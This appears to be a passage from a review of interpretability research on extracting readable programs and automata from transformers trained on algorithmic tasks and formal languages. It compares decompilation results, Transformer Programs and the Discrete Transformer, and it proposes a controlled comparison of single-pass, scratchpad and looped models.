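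A transformer adds the results of all its components into one vector per position, which makes the vector's numbers hard to interpret. The translation keeps each contribution as a separate variable, defined by the path it took through the network. For example, one variable might hold the tokens as averaged by the second attention head of the first layer. These contributions add up to the original vector, so the program produces exactly the same output as the transformer. This assumes that layer normalization, which divides each vector by a measure of its own spread, can be replaced by a fixed factor.

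The resulting program can be very large. In a model with four heads per layer, each head makes a new version of every existing variable, and the feed-forward part then doubles the total. The number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20,000 over four layers. Each head also needs a line for every pair of variables it might compare. The fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables, which form 4 million pairs, so its four heads account for 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

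The next step is to remove everything the model does not need. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues replace a contribution with a constant, which carries no information about the input, and measure how much the output changes. They train switches for all the contributions at once, penalizing each contribution kept and any change in the model's output. To avoid handling millions of lines, they first prune connections between whole components and then expand only what is left. Finally, they try to replace the remaining matrices with standard operations, such as "attend to positions with the same token".

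They count the decompilation as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. An input counts as a match only if the two agree at every position where the model received a training signal. Since the program is compared with the model rather than with the correct answer, it could match a model that is wrong.

For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, pruning cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to 3. In plain words, they are:

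```
average  = the average of all the tokens
scores   = average
answer   = the token with the highest score
```

On a b b c, the average is 1/4 a, 1/2 b and 1/4 c, so the answer is b. For a one-layer model trained on the same task, extraction started with 56 lines and ended with an equivalent program.

Another example is the language of balanced brackets nested at most four deep, where the model has to give the symbols allowed next. Its program computes what share of the text so far consists of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker at the start. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share provides the unit for comparing the other two. The program then applies these rules:

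| Next symbol | Allowed if |
|---|---|
| opening bracket | opening − closing < 4 |
| closing bracket | opening > closing |
| end of string | opening = closing |

An automaton for this task would have a state for each depth from 0 to 4 and a table of transitions between them. The extracted program instead computes the depth as the difference between two counts. This rule is general, but it does not compute each depth from the previous one.

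### Which models yielded a program

The models trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols. If a model scored at least 90% on lengths 101 to 150, the table counts it as generalizing. These are the results for the best model on each task:

| Tasks | Generalized | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

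Parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols were the three algorithmic tasks that failed on both counts. The best parity model was 94% accurate at the training lengths and 63% accurate on the longest inputs. Two of the three languages that failed are closely related to parity. One requires an even length and an even number of ones, and the other requires the difference between the numbers of zeros and ones to be divisible by three. The method did decompile a model for even-length strings of a's, a task that depends only on positions.

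The five languages on which a model generalized but yielded no program are:

- strings without three zeros in a row
- balanced brackets nested at most three deep
- strings of a's whose length is a multiple of four
- repetitions of abab
- strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0

All five models were perfect on the longest inputs. Decompilation failed because layer normalization could not be replaced with a fixed factor. For the brackets, this problem seems specific to one model, since the method worked for depths of 2, 4 and 12. The last language is a memory unit, which has no C-RASP program, so the failure to extract one agrees with the theory. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suspect that the model scored perfectly because the test was not hard enough.

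The pattern is less consistent outside these selected models. The researchers also trained ten models with different random starting weights for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, they decompiled two models although none of the ten generalized. On copying a string backwards, they decompiled nine models and only eight generalized. Other models generalized but could not be decompiled, including three on a copying task.

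The criterion is also harder to meet for models that do not generalize, because a program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 symbols, including the irregular mistakes it makes beyond its training lengths. The researchers therefore took six models that were almost perfect in training but failed on long inputs, and compared programs with them only up to length 50. They could then decompile three of the six. For the other three, the match stayed close to zero, so their correct answers on short inputs must come from something more complicated than the method can express.

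A successful program may still disagree with the model on one input in ten. Standard operations replaced only 34% of the attention comparisons, 30% of the output steps and 19% of the feed-forward operations. To understand the rest, a reader has to examine matrices or sample inputs and outputs.

### General rules or visible steps?

Many single-pass models that generalize yield short programs, so a rule does not have to be written out or iterated before it can be extracted. The recurrent networks that Weiss and colleagues studied repeat one step by design, but the ones that had not generalized yielded only large automata or none. These results suggest that extraction depends more on whether the model has a general rule than on whether it goes through the states one at a time. This makes sense because a general rule is often short, while a collection of special cases takes many states or lines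 to describe.

One objection is that decompilation succeeded on tasks that already suit a single pass. Transformers tend to generalize on tasks that a C-RASP program can solve by counting and comparing. Nobody could test decompilation on a single-pass model with a general rule for parity, because training did not produce one. A model may need written steps or loops to learn a general rule for parity or A5, and without such a rule there is nothing general to extract.

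The Tomita grammars offer some support for this objection. The transformers neither generalized nor yielded a program on three formal languages, all of them Tomita grammars, and Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton for each from a recurrent network. The two studies used different networks and extraction methods, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the results fit the view that iteration helps extraction mainly by helping the model generalize.

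### Networks built to be readable

Another option is to restrict a transformer so that its weights translate directly into code. In Transformer Programs, which Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced in 2023, each layer reads and writes separate named variables. An attention head either copies a value from one position or adds up values from all matching positions, and the feed-forward parts are lookup tables. Each component starts training with a mixture of possible choices and gradually narrows to one. A converter can then turn the network into Python.

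Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, examined such programs on nine small tasks. In one task, the program has to label each symbol with the number of times it occurs in the input. One learned program got every answer in the test sample right, but it answered "six" when given seven copies of the symbol 4, an input within the training range. Its code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no label "seven" to choose, because no training example had required that answer. A random test is unlikely to reveal this error, because only one in 46,656 random strings of seven symbols, drawn from six, consists of a single repeated symbol.

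Lee, Oozeer and Quirke then added examples with larger counts and trained five new models. All five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. This is a good argument for readable networks, because tracing a wrong answer to a cause in the code led to a successful repair. The result does not extend to longer inputs, though.

Their other results are less encouraging. The addition program got 75% of its output tokens right but only 2.7% of whole answers, a difference that the usual measure of accuracy does not show. Better training data and other changes raised whole-answer accuracy to 76.3%. The sharpening can also destroy what a model has learned. At one point in training, an addition model that still used mixtures solved 90.5% of sums, while the program extracted from the same weights solved 14.2%.

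Readable code can also be hard to understand. Each of the programs for ranking symbols by frequency had over 2,000 lines of Python and 96 learned components. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke could trace individual mistakes, such as a correct count that shifted the scores towards a wrong answer, but they could not recover the whole algorithm.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) restricts the network further. In its Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number, every attention head points to one position, and each small feed-forward unit usually combines two numbers. After training, the researchers test whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as always pointing one place back or to the largest value in a window. For each feed-forward unit, they use symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fits its inputs and outputs. They report results comparable to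 an earlier method for recurrent networks, and their method also handles tasks with continuous intermediate values.

One of their examples is the parity of the last two bits. A head fetches the previous bit, and the program combines it with the current one by exclusive-or (a + b − 2ab). But Adriaensen and Maene cite a proof that transformers can't express the parity of a whole string if each attention head picks out a single position. This restriction makes the network easy to read, but it also prevents heads from averaging over positions, which a single pass needs to count ones.

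### A fair comparison

None of these studies applied the same extraction method to a single-pass model, a scratchpad model and a looped model trained on the same automaton. Their results therefore don't separate the effect of using a scratchpad or loop from the effects of the task, the training and the extraction method.

A study comparing rule extraction from single-pass, scratchpad and looped transformers would need some tasks on which all three can generalize, such as brackets nested at most four deep. If the rule is easier to extract from one of them on those tasks, the reason can't be that the others failed to learn a general rule. The study should also include parity and A5, to show how much writing out steps and looping help on tasks where a single pass is likely to fail.

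The models should have layers of the same size and train on the same strings. They also need the same state labels, because otherwise an advantage for scratchpads could come from the extra labels. The single-pass model would output the state after every symbol, the scratchpad model would write it in the scratchpad, and the looped model would output the state after k symbols at loop k. Results vary so much between runs that each type of model needs at least ten random starts, and the experimenters should report every run instead of only the best.

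L* works with any of the three models, since it needs only strings and the model's answers. But it can't settle the question alone, because two models that give the same answer to every string will produce the same automaton from the same queries, whatever happens inside them. L* would therefore serve as a baseline for testing whether an extractor with access to the steps does better. One could give this extractor the written states of the scratchpad model, the vectors between the loops of the looped model, and the vectors between the layers of the single-pass model. It should not be given the number of states or told which symbol belongs to which step.

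Experimenters must test whether the extracted automaton equals the correct one, which an algorithm can decide exactly, and measure how often it agrees with the model, both at the training length and at, say, two and ten times that length. The parity automata that Adriaensen and Maene extracted would pass the first test and fail the second. Experimenters should also count the computation, because a query of 100 symbols takes one pass in a single-pass model and about 100 passes in a scratchpad model.

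The most informative comparison would be between models that are equally accurate on long strings. If extraction is easier or more accurate with access to written states or loops than with access to ordinary layers, then the visible steps themselves help. If the type of access makes no difference, and the models that are hard to extract a rule from are the ones that fail on long strings, then extraction depends on whether the model has learned a general rule.
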